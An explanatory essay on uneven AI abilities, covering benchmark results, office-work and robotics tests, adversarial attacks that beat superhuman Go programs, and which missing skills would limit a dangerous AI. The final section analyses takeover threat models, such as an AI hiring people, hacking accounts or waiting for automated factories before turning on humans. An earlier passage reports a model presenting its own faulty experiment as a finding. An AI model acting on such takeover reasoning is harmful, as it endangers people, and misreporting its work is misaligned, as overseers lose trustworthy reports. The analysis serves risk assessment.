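Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in tests like ARC-AGI but do little better than guess at graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on the science questions but poorly on the puzzles, so people and these models can't be ranked on a single scale of ability.

In September 2026, researchers extended a single-score index of Epoch AI's to four abilities. They also added nine groups of people, including average adults and committees of experts, and treated each group as another test-taker. The method estimates four abilities for every test-taker, and how much each test depends on each ability:

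expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty)

Here g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question, and S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The researchers looked for the abilities, weights and difficulties that best reproduced the known scores, then named each ability after the tests that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical tests | The best models compared with people |
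|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics questions | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Reading and general-knowledge tests | Unknown, because the scores come from older models |

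AI systems outscore experts on science tests partly because they remember more. On one chemistry test, experts scored 43 per cent and the best model 81 per cent, but the questions cover the whole field and no chemist remembers all of it. The researchers say the gap reflects breadth of recall more than skill at research.

The comparison had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, or about six per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers. The researchers then required the estimates to rate experts at least as high as generalists at everything, and nudged them towards rating newer models above older ones in the same family.

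Even with these assumptions, the ten runs produced two different estimates of how people compare with the best models, and the two fit the scores equally well. In six runs, the best models had probably passed average adults at fluid intelligence. In the other four, they hadn't, but they were about to overtake every human group at agentic work.

The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The researchers tried a version in which a test required all the abilities at once, but its estimates did not converge. Their index can therefore show that models outperform people on an ability, but not on every task that uses it. The index also predates GPT-6 Astra and the models that followed.

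### Peaks and gaps in late 2026

Mathematics is one of the strongest areas for AI systems. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that its new model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

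The same model did much worse at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results as they would an employee's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The graders would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

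The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When Hong and colleagues asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 produced one with too much information to be readable. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

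Newer models have not changed the overall result. Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

Longer projects are harder still. AA-Briefcase, a test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, simulates office projects that last several weeks, with thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored highest but met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

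A model can score that low and still do much of the work competently. If a project had 20 independent criteria and a model had an 85 per cent chance of meeting each one, the model would meet them all only about 4 per cent of the time. Good professionals might not meet every item on a long checklist either. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. The stronger models tended to do the obvious parts and miss details that could be found only by combining several sources.

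Ethan Mollick, who called o3 a "Jagged AGI" in 2025, now uses the phrase for Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking the model to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick thinks the model is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors.

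Some of the gaps are in judging what a person wants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked it to do. This is one commentator's assessment, though most of the user feedback he gathered was also negative.

The most obvious weakness is physical work. In November, Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, and that GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models racked five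 dishes in total.

Grasping was the main problem, and this may be partly due to the control software. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With better control software and no change to the model, it succeeded in all ten, in about a quarter of the time. We also don't know how well a person would load a dishwasher by writing code for the same robot.

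Systems built for robots do better at some household work. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and hanging up a shirt, and expected them to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But robots that can complete chosen challenges are still far from reliable in an ordinary home. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford University's finding that robots fail at about 88 per cent of household tasks.

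### A gap that closed in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, seemed to expose a basic weakness in AI. People had solved every game without training or being told the goal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score among the leading models, 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The test's designers wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that they knew of no other general test of agents that AI had not yet mastered.

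The scoring made the gap look wider than a simple count of solved games would have. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that finishes a level but needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 1 per cent.

Claude Opus 5 raised the best official score from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize credited better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may also have trained the model on similar puzzles, because it developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when one game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, but they can't establish what data Anthropic used.

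Part of the gap came from the standard test setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on both setups, and the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard one and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. Its standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, while its adapted scores were always at least 96.7 per cent. The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who also remember their recent thoughts. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it gives every developer's models the same conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should manage with its own notes.

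*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the adapted setup in November. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. The winner of a separate competition for open-source programs that can run offline scored 72.56 per cent, so progress was not confined to the largest companies.

A weakness that looked basic in March had mostly disappeared by November. Developers largely fixed it by building new models and changing how those models keep track of a game, so this doesn't show that an AI could have fixed it alone. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that they represent the complexity of the real world.

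### Where the unevenness comes from

Developers can improve a model fastest at verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives this as one reason to expect AI to stay uneven. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A proof checker can give one immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Toner also mentions planning a child's summer, which means fitting together camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans. The work isn't intellectually demanding, but it would be hard to write a program to score the result.

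Epoch AI's office tests fit this explanation, since the models did best at coding and data analysis. Even on these tasks, an automatic check can miss part of what matters. Reed (2026) points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic grading accepts on SWE-bench, a programming test.

Some tasks depend on context that nobody has written down and that is hard to put into a prompt. For example, a colleague of Toner's manages grants at Georgetown University, which involves using several awkward computer systems, working from guidance that is sometimes out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception.

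Two tests from autumn 2025 suggest that context matters. OpenAI's GDPval gave models self-contained tasks and everything they needed to complete them, and Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching experienced professionals, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Models seemed weaker in jobs that require inferring what a client wants. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent produced acceptable work only 2.5 per cent of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. Missing context probably explains only part of the difference, because the Index also included different kinds of work, such as product design and game development.

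A brilliant new employee would also lack this context, but would pick it up by asking people. Such poor results may therefore be due more to a lack of access to information than to a lack of ability. An AI that could talk to colleagues and remember their answers might improve without becoming more intelligent.

AI may be able to do the physical work in one job but not in a closely related one. Toner notes that robots can already mix some powders and liquids and measure the properties of the result, which is useful for certain kinds of materials research. Her husband, a chemist, does a different kind of research, in which he builds parts in a machine shop and replaces the ones that don't quite work. An AI could read every paper in his field without learning to do this.

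The remaining cause Toner gives is that AI faces opponents in some settings. A military system has opponents who want it to fail, unlike an AI that a scientist uses in the laboratory.

Reed puts more weight on the choice of training data. One company that builds practice environments for AI says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. If skills have to be added one at a time, a model's strengths will reflect its developers' priorities. AI companies work hard to automate their own work, which would help explain why models are so good at programming.

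The written record also captures some jobs better than others. Code on the internet is programmers' actual work, whereas most writing about other jobs only describes them. A model might therefore write well about negotiation but still negotiate poorly. Reed compares learning a job from such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Some researchers suspect a deeper cause. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that language models learn by passively predicting text, while people learn by acting on the world and seeing what happens. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest version of this view, because the model learned unfamiliar games by acting in them, usually in fewer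 actions than people needed. Models could still generalise poorly outside such tidy settings.

Another common explanation is that evolution made people good at whatever helped our ancestors survive, such as recognising faces and understanding one another. Coey replies in *On Jaggedness* (2026) that AI has steadily caught up on these skills. A skill's long evolutionary history therefore doesn't seem to guarantee that people will stay better at it than AI.

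### Why a higher average may not be enough

If AI improves at everything together, it might eventually outperform the best humans even at its weakest tasks, without anyone fixing each weakness separately. How far its average performance would have to rise depends on the number of tasks and how much its performance varies across them.

Suppose we score a future AI on each task in human standard deviations above the average person. Suppose also that its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and are independent across tasks. We count the AI as superhuman at any task where it scores at least 4.

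If the system's average score is 6, it has a 2.3 per cent chance of falling short on a given task. The chance that it succeeds at all of 100 tasks is 0.977 to the power of 100, or about 10 per cent. The table gives the chance that it falls short on at least one.

| Average score | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 8.75 | 0.01% | 1% |

Falling just short of 4 would hardly matter, since a score of 3.5 beats all but about one person in 4,300. A skill gap requires a score no better than a good human's, say 2. An AI that averages 6 would have to score four standard deviations below its own average on a task to have a gap there. The chance of at least one gap is then 0.3 per cent for 100 tasks and 27 per cent for 10,000.

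These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The least realistic is that tasks are independent, because many draw on the same abilities. An AI that can't judge whether people are bluffing will probably do badly at poker, negotiation and police interviews. If failures cluster like this, the AI is more likely to have none, but also more likely to have many if it has any. What counts as a separate task is also unclear, and counting 14,000 skills instead of 232 work activities changes the answer even though the AI is the same.

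The spread might grow as AI improves. Coey thinks the gap between models' best and worst performance has been increasing. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, an AI that averages 8 again has a 2.3 per cent chance of falling short on each task. The bell curve may also underestimate how often very bad results occur. A system that has never learned to grasp objects may fail completely at laundry instead of doing it slightly worse than other tasks.

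A threshold of 4 is also too low to mean literally "better than every human". If eight billion people's scores followed a bell curve, about 250,000 of them would be above 4 and the best would be near 6.3. On some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, no score that high is possible. The example also assumes the AI's abilities are fixed, but the AI might notice a weakness and practise.

Coey points out that if an AI is very uneven, most of its skills will be far beyond human level by the time its worst skill reaches that level. In the example, an AI whose weakest skill out of 10,000 has just become superhuman would typically average about 7.7.

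### Will the gaps close?

Morris and colleagues expect AI's abilities to remain uneven, but acknowledge that this may be true only of the present stage of AI. The skills a system lacked at first would matter little if it could teach itself those skills, or if automated researchers could add them, as in the AI 2027 scenario.

Toner disagrees with this mostly on timing. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that an uneven AI could be very disruptive in the meantime. But some abilities may arrive years before others, and a forecast that covers only the end result leaves those years out.

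Reed goes further and argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Getting good at most tasks takes practice on real problems. For many tasks the relevant data do not exist yet, so learning more from each example would not help. An AI working alone in a data centre couldn't simulate the problems either, because it wouldn't know what counts as success at a task it didn't understand. For instance, how customers will respond to a new product may not be settled until someone offers it to them.

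The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its own tests without gaining the skills they are supposed to measure. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own faulty experiment is a small example of how this could happen.

Reed argues that nobody could develop a system that learns very fast without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Reed is responding to the objection that automated researchers need only build such a system, which could be deployed with many gaps and fill them as it worked, as a capable person does in a new job.

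Reed wrote this in May, when models still did very badly at ARC-AGI-3. The models released since then can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and some get better at a long board game with practice. Training models on mathematics also makes them better at programming and science. These findings make it less plausible that every skill needs its own practice data. They are less relevant to persuading voters or running a restaurant, where results come slowly and depend on what other people do.

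Even on Reed's view, the gaps would close as companies put AI to work and collected the results, and Reed adds that AI companies might build their own factories to get the data. The disagreement is then about whether AI gains the missing skills within months of automated AI research or only after years of use in the wider economy.

It is hard to tell how quickly the gaps are closing, because the choice of tests distorts the record in both directions. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its office tests once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Researchers often retire tests this way, so the tests in use always show AI failing at something, even if the number of gaps is shrinking. But the gaps people have seen closing are ones that somebody had already made a test for, often with a prize. ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast a well-measured weakness can disappear. Weaknesses that nobody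 has measured may be disappearing more slowly, and published scores would not show it.

When an AI system faces opponents, its developers have no fixed list of weaknesses to work through. Even if they repair every failure they know about, opponents will look for others.

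## Can a system that beats every human still lose to an amateur?

The best Go programs are far stronger than any professional, yet amateurs have beaten several of them with a single trick. Go is a clean test of whether superhuman skill protects a system from opponents looking for its weaknesses, because the skill gap is huge, each turn offers a limited set of moves, and the rules determine the winner.

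In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of the same color form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned Go by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo also looks ahead, using the network to evaluate positions that might follow. The 2022 version played about as well as a weak professional without looking ahead, and was superhuman when it evaluated more than about 128 positions per move.

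### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played about a million games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. It could check what KataGo's network would suggest in any position, but it could not see the values inside the network. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

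The first attacker got KataGo, which was playing without look-ahead, to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding early passes, then trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

The new attacker first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones, and the attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring and wins.

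In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before the tenth move. The attacker set up the inner group on move 20 and began surrounding the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. In many games, its estimate stayed above 99 per cent until just before the capture.

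Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but not enough.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. A powerful home computer needs more than an hour per move to examine ten million positions.

Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, or about 10 per cent by a later estimate. An earlier version of the attacker took less than 8 per cent and still won 94 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

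The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about the level of a beginner on a public server. Almost any amateur can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

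Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. People have since used the trick themselves against both, as well as against FineArt and Sai.

### Average and worst-case performance

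A program's average performance depends on which opponents it usually meets:

average win rate = sum of (share of games against each opponent × win rate against that opponent)

A game-playing program's worst-case performance is its lowest win rate against any opponent. Suppose it always loses from a kind of position that arises in one ordinary game in 10,000. This lowers its average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice in a thousand-game match. But an opponent who can steer every game into such a position will win every time.

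KataGo therefore plays far above human level on average, but worse than an amateur in its worst case. It is poor at judging whether a ring of stones is safe, though it is otherwise superhuman at Go. Players, including professionals, had used the program for about three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. One likely reason real self-play falls short is that both players use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the player who could capture it is unlikely to try, so the game doesn't reveal the mistake. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes how KataGo's training adds variety by starting some games after a few random moves or from altered positions from earlier games. But this variety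 still comes from KataGo's own play, which rarely produces these rings.

More training by self-play can make the weakness worse. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained two new Go programs this way from scratch and tested them against the original attacker during training. As the programs got stronger, they became more vulnerable to that attacker.

Inefficient play may protect weak players. Beginners often rush to capture stones that are already lost, which wastes moves but can remove the inner group before it becomes dangerous. Wang and colleagues suspect that inefficiency also helped one early version of KataGo survive some attacks, because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead.

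### Three attempts at a repair

To fix this weakness, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began in December 2022 to start about one practice game in 1,250 from a position containing a ring, and he later raised the share. The original attack soon stopped working. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the May 2023 version of KataGo when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

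Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo. Against the version from December 2023, one new attacker won 65 per cent of games with a different ring. Another attacker used no ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary, calls its method the "gift attack". KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did much worse when KataGo looked further ahead.

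Wu added both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, under the same conditions as before, the first won 3 per cent of its games and the second won none. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that used a larger ring, and it won 75 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Adapting it from an earlier attacker took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

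In the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95 per cent of the time, and it could beat the older attackers too. Even so, the last attacker won 42 per cent of its games against the final version when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. To a person, this attacker's rings look much like the earlier ones and are no harder to defend against.

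This repair did make KataGo harder to beat. The researchers also trained two attackers without access to the intermediate versions. These attackers won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096.

The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo's network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested this might be why it misjudged large groups. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but an adapted attacker beat it 78 per cent of the time. Pelrine also beat it by hand, and found this easier than the other attacks.

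In one small test position, black was winning, but the new program gave white an 80 per cent chance of winning. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the program correctly lowered white's chance to 2 per cent.

The table shows how new attackers did against each repaired program at 65,536 positions per move.

| Repaired program | Games the attacker won | Attacker's training as a share of the program's |
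|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last share is high mainly because the transformer had relatively little training.

### Robustness since 2024

Researchers still treat the weakness as a problem. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* cited the attacks as ways to exploit KataGo, which it described as a leading program.

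Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated KataGo-style layers with transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games from the original attacker, this design cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But Wu's repair also worked against the original attacker, and an attacker trained against the new design would be a harder test.

Work on other systems also suggests that old attacks are a poor test of a defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared hundreds of versions of the same attacks on several defended AI agents. The versions that worked best against one defence often failed against another, so a defence can look strong just because nobody has adapted an attack to it.

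Ordinary matches can also fail to show how exploitable an agent is. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each played an opponent trained to exploit it. The experiment used only one such opponent per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Would a general system do better?

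KataGo is a narrow program. A generally superhuman AI might avoid KataGo's problem by reconsidering a suspicious position, noticing that an opponent was setting a trap, or changing how it plays after losing.

KataGo can sometimes correct its mistakes by looking further ahead. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had made a losing move after examining 1,600 future positions. When it examined 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. But an attacker trained against deeper look-ahead set longer traps. In five positions from those games, KataGo still chose a losing move after examining a billion future positions.

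All this look-ahead relies on the same network that misjudges rings. A general AI could check the network's judgement another way, such as by counting the empty points around the ring, and it could also take advice. Tseng and colleagues say the defence is easy to explain to a novice, but KataGo can't use an explanation and had to learn from many practice games. This is a good reason to expect a general AI to close such a gap more easily once it knows about it.

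Noticing the trap in time may be harder. KataGo's estimate of its chances usually doesn't drop until the ring is lost. A general AI might notice that it's odd for such a weak opponent to keep playing, or it might study its first defeat and avoid rings in the next game. Learning from a defeat would be enough in a long match, but not in a single important contest. The experiments can't show how well such learning would work, because KataGo stayed frozen while the attackers learned. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences that update during an attack.

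The repair experiments are most relevant to the third possibility, that an AI could fix itself by changing its training. In these experiments, people identified KataGo's weakness, chose the training examples and retrained the program. This worked against each known attack, but new attacks still succeeded. An AI that used the same methods on itself would probably have the same trouble, even if it knew exactly what had gone wrong.

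Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The main obstacle is the computing needed to find the attacks, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times the amount needed to learn to resist them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one player. *Beyond the Board* names self-play as one possible cause of the weakness, but none of the three repairs replaced self-play.

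People have exploitable blind spots too. Swindlers fool intelligent people, and strong chess players fall into opening traps, so it would be unfair to expect an AI to have no weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues use a more modest standard. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the repaired programs met this standard, since an amateur could defend against the attacks used against them almost every time.

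But people have never faced the same test. The attacker practised against exact copies of KataGo that never changed. Nobody can play a million games against a frozen copy of a Go champion, so we don't know what weaknesses that much practice would reveal in a human. Anyone who obtains a copy of an AI can practise against it in this way. Keeping the AI secret would make this harder, but Pelrine's wins against other people's programs show that an attack developed on one system can work on another.

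## Which missing skills would hold a dangerous AI back, and which would make it worse?

A missing skill holds an AI back only from harms that require the skill. KataGo's blind spot makes it lose games of Go but doesn't make anyone safer, and a gap in a more general system might matter just as little. An AI could write bad poetry and still be dangerous. But it can't outlast the people who run the power stations if it can't keep itself supplied with electricity.

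### Plans and goals

A plan fails if any necessary step fails, but many plans may reach the same goal. A burglar who can't pick locks, for example, can still get into a building with a stolen key.

Morris and colleagues point out that a complex catastrophe, such as a biological attack, rarely depends on one narrow skill. It takes reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field together. This makes any single plan fragile. Suppose a plan needs five skills, and an AI has each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its chance of having all five is

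0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Now suppose that four different plans would reach the same goal, and each needs its own five skills. The chance that the AI can carry out at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.9⁵)⁴ ≈ 0.97

If one skill is common to all four plans, the AI must have that skill and also the other four skills for at least one plan:

0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.9⁴)⁴) ≈ 0.89

| Number of plans | No skills in common | One skill common to all |
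|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 83% | 79% |
| 4 | 97% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 90% |

If the AI lacks a skill that every plan needs, its chance of success is zero, however many plans it has. If it instead lacks a skill that only one of four separate plans uses, its chance falls only from 97 to 93 per cent.

A missing skill protects people when every route to the harm needs it and nothing can replace it. If there is an even chance that something else can do the same job, the AI's chance of success rises from zero to about 49 per cent.

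The numbers are invented, and real skills are not independent. If an AI always had either all five skills or none, a single plan would have a 90 per cent chance of success, and extra plans that needed the same skills would not raise that chance.

The example also assumes that the AI can identify which of its plans will work. If it can't, and people shut it down after its first failure, its chance of success is 59 per cent even with ten plans. AI systems have sometimes failed to recognise their own weaknesses. Toner describes a 2025 experiment in which AI agents competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini reported that the shop's publish button was broken, when the model couldn't click properly.

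### Physical work and industrial supply

Physical work is the most obvious example of a missing skill that might hold a dangerous AI back, since current AI systems do it so badly. Scientists use AI a great deal, but it helps them less with laboratory work, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

An AI can pay people to do physical work, though, and they don't need to know what it is for, just as a courier doesn't need to know why a parcel is being sent. The AI would have to earn or steal the money. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its employees, and the model did badly. Toner recounts that it did little to pursue an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss and made up an address for payments. Newer models are much better at business, so a shortage of money is a weak safeguard.

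An AI could more easily hire people for manual work than for know-how. Toner gives the example of a senior scientist advising a younger colleague over a video call. This is remote work, but the advice draws on decades of hands-on laboratory experience, and Toner doubts that an AI without that experience would do well. One reader of the talk had taught an electronics lab course by video during the pandemic and found it almost impossible.

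The AI could hire an experienced scientist instead, but someone who understands the work well enough to direct it is also more likely to realise what it is for. Hired people are therefore a good substitute in ordinary work, but a less reliable one in a project that an expert would find suspicious.

An AI needs chips, electricity, cooling and spare parts, which millions of people help to provide. An AI that couldn't run a factory could still take over if people kept working, because they would keep supplying all of this. But if it killed everyone, the power stations would stop, so its inability to run industry could prevent it from ruling for long after human extinction.

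An AI's need for human workers gives only limited protection, even against extinction. An AI that understood this need could wait and help people build robots and automatic factories until it could run without human workers, which could take years. An AI that didn't understand it, or didn't care whether it survived, might cause a catastrophe anyway and then stop running.

### Persuasion and long-range planning

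Language models can already persuade ordinary people in short conversations, so a dangerous AI is unlikely to lack this skill completely. Toner suspects that some social skills will arrive much later than others. A model can build a relationship with one person by text, but it is harder to manage a video call full of people with different interests or to earn a supplier's trust over several years.

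Money can often replace persuasion, because most people will do ordinary work for a stranger who pays. Hacking can replace it too, since an AI that breaks into an account doesn't have to persuade anyone to reveal a password. Neither helps much if the plan requires many people to knowingly trust the AI for a long time. However, people may give an AI authority because it does good work, whether or not it is charming.

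Long-range planning, part of the strategising ability on Bostrom's list of superpowers, is harder to replace. An AI could hire a human strategist, but the strategist would have to know the goal and might report it. A purpose-built program can plan far ahead in Go because the rules determine what each move does, but nobody has a comparable simulator for a society. Trial and error works when a failed attempt does little harm, but a plan that depends on secrecy may allow only one attempt.

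For an AI acting alone against people who would stop it, then, long-range planning comes close to being the common skill in the example. In a related hypothesis, Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may be a specialist that can't carry out complicated plans across several fields unless people fill in for its weaknesses. Such a system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities. They say researchers still need to test how unevenness relates to actual risk.

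The protection disappears if a person supplies the plan. A criminal group or a government could do the planning and use the AI only for what its members can't do. The protection also doesn't apply to harms that nobody plans. Thousands of organisations could each hand one more decision to AI because it saves money, and end up unable to take those decisions back.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

Skill at AI research could make up for more missing skills than money can, because an AI that had it might build whatever abilities it lacked. How quickly it could build them depends on the bottlenecks in the research, which are the slow steps that limit overall progress because strength at other steps can't make up for them.

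Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computing in the 1960s, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes on work the AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9

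A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 11, and ten of those days go to the part the AI doesn't help with. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster.

Software companies have already found that human review can limit what they gain from AI agents. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports a Harvard study by Chen and Stratton in which AI agents increased the amount of code by 30 per cent without a significant rise in finished software, because people still had to review the code. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, predicts a similar problem in science, where someone will have to check the large number of ideas AI produces.

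### What AI companies have measured

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code. The company left 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April, so about 88 per cent still needed human input. People also still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong.

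The 88 per cent figure can't be used directly in Amdahl's law, because it is a share of changes and the law uses shares of time. An engineer who spends ten minutes correcting a change that once took a day has contributed to that change, even though the work is now much faster.

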